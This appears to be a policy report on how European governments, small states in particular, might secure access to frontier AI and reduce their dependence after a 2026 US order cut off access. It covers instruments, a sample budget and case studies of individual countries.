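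Britain sets its own tariffs, subsidies and AI rules, apart from some EU law that still applies because of Northern Ireland. Norway sets its own tariffs but belongs to the European Economic Area, so it adopts most single-market law without a vote. A separate European authority polices its subsidies. Switzerland negotiates access to the single market sector by sector and is freer than Norway to write its own rules. EU citizens can generally work in Norway and Switzerland without a visa, but not in Britain. None of the three can use the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument if the US government pressures them.

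### A tracking unit and a security institute

A government that misjudges frontier AI will probably misuse every other policy tool. The cheapest remedy is a unit of a few dozen people who follow new models, try them on government work and brief the head of government. Negele and colleagues proposed a similar unit for the EU, in which a small team of experts under a politically powerful lead author would deliver a preparedness plan within six months. A national government could commission its own version and would benefit from keeping the team together afterwards.

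A report that takes years to write can be out of date soon after it appears. The Dutch government's scientific council spent three and a half years on a 500-page study of AI, published in November 2021. The study did not mention large language models, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and ChatGPT came out a year later.

The centre recommends hiring people with recent industry experience, paying them nearly what industry does, and giving them real authority. Security clearances take 6 to 18 months, which can delay hiring. Staff who hope to return to an AI developer may also be reluctant to criticise it. A compulsory waiting period before they return would help, but it would also deter some good applicants.

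An AI security institute does deeper technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The British government plans to invest another £120 million in it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the spending.

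A national testing institute costs no less in a small country, since testing a model thoroughly takes as much work in Portugal as in Germany. A small country should probably specialise. It could test how models perform in its own language and on its own tax and hospital systems, and rely on friendly institutes for the rest. An institute might take a year or two to become useful. Its main weakness is that developers can refuse to let it test a model early. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot demand access under the AI Act.

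### Power, permits and reserved compute

The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to create "Special Compute Zones", which are sites approved in advance where a data centre can get all its permits from one office. Retired coal plants are good candidates because many have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Private companies would pay for the buildings and chips, so the state would mainly need planners and grid engineers. The Centre expects the zones to cut approval times from years to months. It would prefer one EU regulation for all members, but a country can start by changing its own planning law.

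Electricity may be harder to provide than land. Permits and grid connections for new power plants routinely take five to nine years in Europe. A one-gigawatt data centre would add about 15 per cent to demand in a country of ten million people that uses 60 terawatt-hours a year. Unless supply grew too, households and factories would pay more for power. The government could require operators to supply their own power or use less at peak times, but they might then build elsewhere.

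A zone also doesn't guarantee that the country can use the computers inside it. For essential services, a government can buy its own chips to run a fallback model, or pay a commercial data centre for the right to take over some of its capacity in an emergency. The second option is cheaper, but it relies on an operator that may also have to serve other customers and obey a foreign government.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests that smaller states share secure data centres. This works well for routine use and for training specialist models, but less well as insurance, because an order like the American one in June would hit every partner on the same day. The partners would have to agree beforehand whose hospitals and ministries would get priority.

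### Contracts and good models for officials

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to include the possible withdrawal of an AI model in national risk registers and in infrastructure operators' emergency plans. They also recommend contracts that require notice and a transition period, where suppliers will agree to those terms.

A right to thirty days' notice would help customers if a company retired a model or raised its prices, but it would not have given them more time under the June order, which Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with. More useful terms against a government order would be a refund, the right to export data and agents' instructions in a form that another system can use, and a duty on the supplier to apply for an exemption. These terms would cost little beyond lawyers' time and perhaps a higher price. Governments can include them in new contracts now, but old contracts may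 run for years. A single ministry also has little bargaining power, so governments should buy jointly where they can.

Europe 2031 says that most European civil servants are barred from frontier models on data-protection grounds, even while these models are available, and that this leaves the people who regulate AI with little experience of it. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that governments use ordinary commercial models for routine tasks, checked open-weight or allied models for more sensitive work, and models under full domestic control for the most secret work.

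Within weeks, a government could let officials use commercial models on public documents. At an assumed €40 a month each, licences for 50,000 people would cost €24 million a year. Officials need training, because some will trust wrong answers or paste confidential material into the wrong system. They also need a fallback in case the model is withdrawn.

### Screening takeovers and buying stakes

All 27 EU members already screen foreign takeovers for security risks, and a new EU regulation will make their rules more alike from 17 January 2028. Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) explains the procedure. National authorities will have 45 days for a first review and can then open a deeper investigation, on a timetable that each country sets. Before blocking a deal, they must consider milder remedies, such as limiting the buyer's access to sensitive technology or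 keeping data in the country. The country reviewing the deal still makes the final decision, even if other member states object.

The regulation also closes some loopholes. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) confirms that the regulation covers EU-based buyers whose ultimate owners are outside the EU. Authorities will have at least two years after a deal closes to examine it if the buyer failed to file a required report, and at least 15 months if no report was required.

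Every country must screen deals involving AI and semiconductors, but the AI category may be narrow. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, written before the final text came out, describes it as focused on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence. A toolmaker with valuable production data, the kind of company an American AI developer buys in *Europe 2031*, might therefore fall outside it. A government worried about such purchases would have to add the sector to its own list. The regulation does not require countries to screen new factories or data centres built by foreigners. Takeover rules also would not cover the arrangement Caffarra fears, in which a manufacturer shares its know-how with an American developer without selling any equity.

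Screening foreign buyers needs only a small office, but blocking too many of them may make it even harder for European start-ups to raise money. Investors in young companies often expect to be paid back when a larger firm buys the company.

A government can also buy part of an AI company. At Mistral's September valuation of over €21 billion, €100 million would buy less than 0.5% of the company, far too little to control it. The same sum would give a state real influence over several small firms, most of which would probably fail. In October, HM Treasury announced another £60 million for buying stakes in AI companies. In the EU, such an investment does not normally count as a subsidy if the state invests on the same terms as a private investor. Political pressure to rescue failing companies is a serious risk, because ministers may find it hard to admit that they chose badly.

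### Retraining and income support on the Danish model

Denmark's "flexicurity" model makes it easier for employers to dismiss workers. In return, members of unemployment insurance funds can receive up to 90 per cent of their former pay for up to two years, subject to a cap, and get help with retraining. *Europe 2031* recommends the model but does not estimate its cost.

If supporting one displaced worker for a year costs €25,000 and retraining costs another €5,000, helping 1 per cent of the workers in a country with five million would cost €1.5 billion. An existing welfare system would pay part of this anyway, but the cost is still many times that of any other instrument described here.

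The Danish model may also be poorly suited to job losses from AI. Benefits are capped, so well-paid office workers, many of whom AI may displace, receive much less than 90 per cent of their old salaries. Retraining works only if there are other jobs, and if AI took those too, the scheme would become long-term income support. Copying the model would take years, since it depends on strong insurance funds and on agreements between unions and employers. A government that made dismissals easier without adopting the rest of the model would leave workers worse off.

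The bill could arrive just as AI erodes the tax base. The Centre for Future Generations sees drawbacks in each obvious remedy. Raising company taxes might drive firms away, while taxing AI could slow its adoption. Protecting jobs by law would preserve revenue for a time but make European firms less competitive. The centre urges finance ministries to prepare while employment is still high.

Aldasoro and colleagues found productivity gains without job losses in Europe up to 2024, so the evidence so far does not justify spending €1.5 billion in advance. Better data would help a government decide when to act. Britain plans to spend £10 million a year studying how AI will change jobs. A government could also pass a law now that would automatically increase support if unemployment rose sharply in the occupations most exposed to AI.

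### Talent visas

A talent visa lets skilled foreigners move quickly and usually bring their family. The visa itself costs the state very little. A government could set a two-week deadline for decisions, accept job offers from approved laboratories without further checks, and help with housing and schools. It could introduce most of this within a year, since EU members control how many non-EU workers they admit.

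Fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States than before, so this is a good time to recruit them. But they will want interesting work and enough chips to do it, and providing both costs much more than issuing visas. Britain's public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. At the same rate per person, a country of ten million would spend about £58 million a year. Foreign recruits may be unable to get security clearance for the most sensitive government jobs, so recruiting abroad cannot replace training people at home. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest incentives for graduates to stay, since a country gains little from training experts who then leave.

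### How twenty options fared in five AI futures

Nobody knows which kind of AI future governments should prepare for. The Centre for Future Generations therefore looked for policies that would be useful in all five of these:

- **Plateau:** progress slows, and good open-weight models spread widely.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate and could dictate terms.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete at the expense of safety.
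- **Diplomacy:** an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own development and improves very quickly.

The centre began with more than forty options. Seven of its staff independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and practical difficulty. They also judged how each option would perform in each future and chose their ten favourites. The centre kept the twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those its staff felt most confident about.

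Investment in basic AI safety research was the only option to get the most favourable score for urgency, feasibility and difficulty. AI-assisted cyber defence came close, with a moderate difficulty score. The centre rated four others very urgent: hiring experts, compute zones, research on preventing the misuse of models, and a unified EU capital market. The capital market also scored worst for both feasibility and difficulty, and no country can create one alone. National governments can start on their own with hiring, cyber defence, secure data centres and tax planning.

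The centre supports making European industry indispensable to AI developers. This policy did well across the futures, but the centre considers it less relevant in Takeoff, where automation might bypass European factories. The policy would therefore give Europe less bargaining power in Takeoff, even though Europe would need it most there.

The exercise is a useful checklist, but its scores are weak evidence. All seven scorers worked for the same organisation, and most of the options came from that organisation's earlier work. The Centre for Future Generations lists Daan Juijn as an author of the report, and he also co-wrote *Europe 2031* and the RAND Europe study, so the three are not independent of one another. The six very urgent options in the report's conclusion also differ slightly from those in its scorecards, with semiconductor leverage and simpler digital rules replacing hiring and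 misuse research.

The method also favours options that help in every future over those that insure against one bad outcome. Suppose one policy is worth 2 in every future, while another is worth 8 in Arms Race and nothing elsewhere. The second is better for any government that puts the chance of Arms Race above 25 per cent, but a search for robust options would probably discard it. The centre did not assess costs in detail or score how the options depend on one another, although it warns governments against picking only a few. It also finished the exercise before the June order, and none of the twenty options covers contract terms for losing access to a model.

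### Which instruments serve which strategy

A government may not yet want to commit to bargaining for access, building frontier AI, reducing dependence or seeking a treaty. The table gives a rough judgement of which instruments would directly help with each.

| Instrument | Access | Building | Less dependence | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
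| Talent visas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power and permits | Yes | Yes | Only if Europeans control some of the capacity | No |
| Reserved compute | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Continuity contracts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Public stakes in European firms | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good models for officials | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retraining and income support | Yes | No | No | No |

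Experts are useful whatever a government decides, because the same people could judge an access deal, test a European model, choose a fallback or check whether another country was obeying a treaty. Screening takeovers helps a government bargain by protecting industries that others need, and reserving compute helps by making a cut-off less damaging.

Retraining and government use of good models mainly help a country that imports AI and wants to use it widely. They may still be worth having for other reasons, such as that workers who lose their jobs need help regardless of who built the model.

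### A first-year budget for a country of ten million

The example below assumes a country with a GDP of €400 billion and a GDP per person close to the EU average, and exchange rates of €1.15 to the pound and $1.14 to the euro. It includes cyber defence because that did so well in the centre's exercise, and because Woodward and Rogoyski expect money spent on basic security to give more protection than money spent on training a model. The staff numbers, salaries and quantities are assumptions unless the table gives a source.

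| Item | First-year cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking unit | €6 million | 30 people at €200,000 each, including overheads |
| Security institute | €20 million | 50 people at €250,000, plus €7.5 million for computing and safety research grants |
| Permits and site preparation | €15 million | 100 planners and engineers at €100,000, plus €5 million for grid studies |
| Reserved compute | €40 million | 1,000 chips at $40,000, plus €5 million for power and staff |
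| Continuity contracts | €3 million | 20 lawyers and buyers at €150,000 |
| Good models for officials | €24 million | 50,000 licences at €40 a month |
| Takeover screening | €4 million | 30 people at about €130,000 |
| Public stakes | €50 million | Ten investments of €5 million |
| Retraining pilot | €60 million | 2,000 workers at €30,000 |
| Talent visas | €8 million | 200 relocation grants of €30,000, plus 20 staff at €100,000 |
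| AI-assisted cyber defence | €22 million | HM Treasury's £130 million for two British schemes, scaled by population and treated as one year's spending |
| Total | €252 million | About 0.06 per cent of GDP, or €25 per person |

The tracking unit, security institute and talent visas help with all four strategies and together cost €34 million, less than a seventh of the total. The reserved chips could run about fifteen copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, for urgent public services only.

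Some of the spending would not recur every year, so the second year would cost about €167 million without new chips or stakes. The budget leaves out ordinary research funding and the large data centres themselves, which private companies would finance.

A government would probably struggle to spend the whole budget in the first year. If clearances took a year and the institute hired only half its staff, some of the salary money would go unused, though the government would still need the expertise. Job losses could instead require a larger budget, since helping 1 per cent of workers would cost €1.5 billion, about six times the first-year total.

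## How individual European states have positioned themselves

Most governments have built on something they already had, such as a chip-machine maker, hydropower, a supercomputer or close ties with Washington, rather than spreading their money evenly. None of the countries described here has announced a guarantee of continued access to frontier models.

### Britain, France and Germany

Britain chose to stay close to the American developers. Early testing by its AI Security Institute shows ministers what new models can do. A newer body, the Sovereign AI unit, has up to £500 million to support British AI. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) compares the unit to a venture capital firm. Its investments include Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design drugs. Alphabet founded Isomorphic, so the investment may strengthen British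 drug research without making Britain much less dependent on American companies.

Close ties have not given Britain a secure supply. The June order cut off British users too. In April, OpenAI had paused its British data-centre project, apparently because of energy costs and regulation, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026).

France has tried to own more of the AI technology it uses. Its armed forces can already run models from Mistral, a French company, on French computers, which is a real gain in independence. Its nuclear plants produce about two-thirds of its electricity. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion in mostly private investment pledges, but the planned data centres will take years to build and will mostly need American chips. France has also looked beyond its traditional allies,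 and Yew and colleagues note that it is working with the United Arab Emirates and India on shared AI infrastructure.

Germany is relying on its manufacturers. In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a €1 billion computing centre in Munich for industrial customers, with up to 10,000 Nvidia chips. Germany also has a little-known role in the chip supply chain. According to Liu, it and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, although China is the largest source of the raw material. This gives Germany some influence over China, but withholding purified silicon would do little to secure American models.

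### The Netherlands: a supplier under pressure from both sides

ASML gives the Netherlands the strongest position in Europe in the chip supply chain, but it has also made the country a target of foreign pressure. The United States has repeatedly pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China, and China has put pressure on the Netherlands through a much simpler product.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there. Many of these chips cost only a few cents, but carmakers use them in large numbers and warned that production lines could stop within weeks. ASML's monopoly did not protect the Netherlands from this shortage of basic parts. The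 Dutch government suspended the order giving it this control on 19 November, after China had begun allowing exports again.

Dutch public money has gone largely into keeping ASML at home. In 2024, when the company was considering expansion abroad, the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and technical education around Eindhoven, or about €140 per Dutch resident. ASML's record sales already bring jobs and tax revenue. But neither hosting ASML nor years of cooperation on export controls has given the Netherlands a right to use American AI models.

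### Norway: hosting without guaranteed access

Norway's cheap hydropower and cool climate attract data centres. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a site near Narvik, in the Arctic. Its *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives a capacity of 230 megawatts, with another 290 to follow, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were each to own half of the site, with OpenAI as one of the first customers.

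The announcement did say that Aker and Nscale would "work to provide priority access" for Norway's start-ups and researchers. This access was to computing power, so a company in Oslo could use the chips to run an open-weight model but would have no claim to OpenAI's next closed one. The announcement did not specify the number of chips or the price.

OpenAI and Nscale then failed to agree on a contract for the Narvik data center, and Microsoft took over the capacity in April 2026. Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there, in addition to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI still plans to use the site through Microsoft, from which it has already agreed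 to buy $250 billion of cloud services.

ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway* reports that Nscale now manages the project alone. Aker was one of the two companies that had promised priority access, so it is unclear how much of that promise remains. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the original project "had the beginnings" of a compute-for-access deal, but that the companies negotiated it before the need to guarantee access to models became urgent. Norway obtained a large investment and perhaps some local computing power, but no guaranteed access to models.

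#### Electricity as a bargaining tool

Norway could still ask for more from future projects, because many companies want its electricity. The Norwegian government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* lists 2,691 megawatts of grid capacity reserved for new data centres and another 4,390 megawatts in the queue. If the new data centres used all their reserved capacity year-round, they would consume about 24 terawatt-hours a year. All Norwegian data centres together used 2.79 terawatt-hours in 2025, 70 per cent more than in 2024, according to the law firm Sands' *Data Centre Regulation*.

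Since 1 July 2026, Norway's government has been able to require grid companies to prioritise some customers on national security grounds (CMS, *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation*, 2026). It could try to use this power to favour data centres that reserve capacity for Norwegian hospitals or guarantee access to models. It would have to show that such terms serve national security, which has been easier to argue since the June order.

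In Norway, municipalities approve data centres, and no national body coordinates them. Parliament has ordered a review of the industry's effects on jobs, security and the grid. BAHR's *Norway and Data centres* says that the review could lead to a licensing system. Licences would be a good place to set access conditions, as long as the government did so before companies started building.

Norway also hosts both American and Chinese companies. Tech Policy Press' *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society* describes a Google site of up to 240 megawatts and a 90-megawatt site near Oslo where TikTok has 50,000 servers. Because TikTok's parent company is Chinese, a supplier would probably need an American licence to provide advanced AI chips for the Oslo site, under the rule that took effect in November. Washington can therefore influence which customers get the best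 chips, even when Norway provides the land and power.

#### Alliances, language models and the oil fund

Norway joined Pax Silica on 6 May 2026. In *Skal Norge bindes til Team Trump?*, Marsdal (2026) compares its place in the alliance to a plastic dinghy without oars trailing behind an American battleship. Marsdal writes that the American welcome emphasised Norway's rare earths, hydropower and wealth fund. Five weeks later, the June order cut off Norwegians too. This is only modest evidence of what the alliance is worth, because Norway's membership was still new and the order made no exception for allies.

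The government has also looked for other partners. In March it agreed with Canada to explore shared computing power and work together on frontier models designed for safety, according to the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). In November it agreed with Britain to explore hosting national computing resources, developing military AI and testing models. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway hopes to follow it with a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

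Norway's government has allocated 1.3 billion kroner, roughly €115 million, to AI research centres. It has set up a task force to find critical digital dependencies, according to the government's *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026* (2026). The National Library's Borealis models cover both written forms of Norwegian, and the library is working on models for Sami. The state spends 20.7 million kroner a year, less than €2 million, on this collaboration, according to Sigma2's *Government Secures Norway's Short-Term Computing Needs*.

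Norway has some financial protection through its oil fund, which owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. If most of the gains from AI go to its owners, Norway will receive some of the money. But small shareholdings do not let Norway decide who may use an AI model, and few other countries have such a fund.

### Switzerland: an open model and a neutral state

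Among small states, Switzerland has gone furthest in building its own model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They publish the parameters, the training code and details of the data, which is much more than most open-weight developers publish and lets outsiders check how they made it.

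Version 1.5 of Apertus, released on 24 July 2026, can also process images and audio. Apertus is meant to give researchers, public bodies and companies a model they can inspect and adapt. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026).

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year and that others have derived more than a hundred versions from it. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 deployments outside the project. One user may download the model many times, and Lavrovsky cannot know every user, so neither the download count nor the deployment count measures how much people use Apertus.

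Some uses of Apertus are easy to verify. Ticino's translation service runs on a version of the smaller model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own computers to prepare local political news and search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages. About 40 per cent of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for other current models.

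These uses suit a model that is well behind the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, the company that adapted Apertus for Ticino, estimated that the first version was two years behind the best American models at launch. The larger model still trails open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested version 1.5 in a service that answers citizens' questions. It found the model better than its predecessor, but too likely to give answers that the sources did not support. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

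Switzerland's Apertus model makes more sense as a way to train experts and as a tool for work in which openness and local languages matter than as a fallback if access to foreign AI is cut off. For a fallback alone, Switzerland would do better to store a stronger open-weight model. The main drawback of Apertus is that it uses scarce public computing power. Ibrahim reports that it takes up a significant share of what is available, and that people disagree about whether it should. The supercomputer used to train it also runs on Nvidia chips, so Switzerland controls the model but still needs American hardware to train the next one.

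Neutrality gives Switzerland a second possible role, as a mediator. In the 1970s, Switzerland, Austria, Sweden and other neutral or non-aligned states helped NATO and the Soviet bloc reach the Helsinki agreement on European security. Greminger (2026), in *The Agency of Middle Powers in a Fragmented and Polarised World*, argues that such states still have influence as mediators if others consider them reliable and skilled. Switzerland plans to host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, but getting states to attend is much easier than getting them to agree. The United States also placed Switzerland in the middle tier of its 2025 chip caps despite its neutrality.

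### Estonia: adopting early

Estonia has 1.4 million people and offers nearly all its public services online, so its officials and citizens are used to new software. In 2025 its government agreed with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to secondary schools. The programme, AI Leap, was due to begin that September with about 20,000 pupils.

This gives Estonia experience that countries without such programmes lack. Teachers find out where the models fail, and the government learns what training people need. But the number of pupils with access doesn't show whether they learn more. A better test would compare pupils in schools that started earlier with pupils in similar schools that started later. The schools will also come to rely on an American service unless they practise using another one.

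Norway is trying a public language model, Borealis, in schools in at least one municipality. In August 2026, ninth-grade pupils there were about to get a homework chatbot built on it, designed to answer in Norwegian and understand Norwegian schools, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). ChatGPT is more capable, but no foreign government can withdraw Borealis. Schools could teach with ChatGPT and keep Borealis for sensitive work and emergencies.

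Estonian has only about a million speakers, so foreign developers have little commercial reason to serve it well. The state can help by publishing text and speech recordings that anyone may use for training, which should improve both foreign and local models. But publishing the data does not give Estonia much leverage, because the government cannot withhold it afterward.

### Austria: inviting Anthropic

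On 28 June 2026, while the American controls were in force, the Austrian government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Pröll proposed that the EU consider hosting Anthropic (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). He acknowledged that people would doubt whether it could be done (The Next Web, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026).

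Pröll argued that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the latest technology overnight, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. That is true, but American customers lost access too. He offered Anthropic legal certainty, market access, capital and shared values, but did not specify how a move to Europe would work, according to UC Today's *Anthropic in the EU?*.

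This offer does not cover computing power, which was the subject of one of Leicht's objections to moving the whole company. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, agrees with Pröll that predictable law has become more attractive since the US government's interventions, but points out that a company in Europe would still need American chips and cloud services.

The US government lifted the controls two days after Austria released the letter, for unrelated reasons. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that in July members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about security and Europe's reliance on the company. The letter gave the Commission a new idea and required almost nothing of Austria, but the idea remains a proposal. It would be more realistic for Austria to offer Anthropic compute in exchange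 for access.

### What each strategy needs

| Strategy and example | What it needs | Already measurable | Still a plan or promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise: the Netherlands | A product that others cannot replace, and partners who share the cost of retaliation | ASML's sales and tax payments | Any exchange of supplies for model access |
| Host: Norway | Spare power, quick permits, and access terms agreed before construction | Grid reservations, electricity use and signed leases | Most of the new computing capacity, and priority access to it |
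| Adopt early: Estonia | Digital public services, trained staff and a second supplier | Pupils and teachers with access | Better learning and higher productivity |
| Build an open model: Switzerland | A public supercomputer, researchers and suitable tasks | Downloads, test scores and known deployments | Apertus 2.0, due in 2027 |
| Attract a developer: Austria | Computing power, capital and a company willing to move | Nothing yet | The whole proposal |
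| Align with one power: Britain | A partner that keeps its promises when its own security is at stake | Models tested before release | Secure access during a dispute |

Estonia's approach is the easiest to copy, since any government can buy licences and train teachers. Switzerland's takes years of investment in universities and computers. Few countries can copy the Dutch position, because ASML took decades to build it. Hosting is an option for more countries, but Norway's experience suggests that a government should not let the companies set the access terms.

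Hedging between the United States and China is possible but risky for an American ally. Greminger describes Türkiye's purchase of Russian S-400 anti-aircraft missiles as an attempt to gain bargaining power within NATO. The United States responded by expelling Türkiye from the F-35 fighter programme. Hedging works only if both suppliers value the country enough to tolerate its dealings with the other.

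Serbia, which belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, has more freedom to hedge. It bought Huawei equipment for its state data centre and for surveillance cameras in Belgrade, but also a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. These purchases are several years old, so they are poor evidence that a European state could still buy the most advanced AI from both China and the United States.

### Pooling with other small states

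Singapore and Rwanda argued for cooperation in the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which they presented at the United Nations in September 2024. They wrote it for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries that originally limited membership to countries of up to ten million people. In Yew and colleagues' summary, the playbook's argument is that states should pursue sovereignty through recognised coalitions, which can combine their members' demand and talent, rather than through isolation.

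Small states can save a lot by sharing institutions. Norway, Switzerland, Austria and Estonia each have fewer than ten million people, and about 25 million together. The security institute in the earlier budget cost €20 million a year, which would be nearly €15 per resident if Estonia funded it alone and about 80 cents if the four countries shared it. They could also negotiate one set of contract terms for their ministries, although an American developer could still afford to lose such a small market.

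Pooling works best for things that every member can use at once, such as test results, language tools and model contracts, and less well for emergency computing. The countries also have to agree on what to share with the United States. Norway, for example, has joined the American-led alliance Pax Silica, and a neutral partner might object to sending test results to that alliance.

Liu warns that when a country exploits another's dependence to apply pressure, it can end that dependence. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu prefers small coalitions in which each member contributes something different, and gives the example of optical parts for AI chips, which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies supply between them. That arrangement grew out of business between companies, so it does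 not show that governments could create one by agreement.

Governments have started with modest steps. In November 2026, Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement about relying too heavily on a few suppliers for critical digital services. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs their cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Shared staff, a common budget or a joint test of a new model would show that the group had moved beyond statements.
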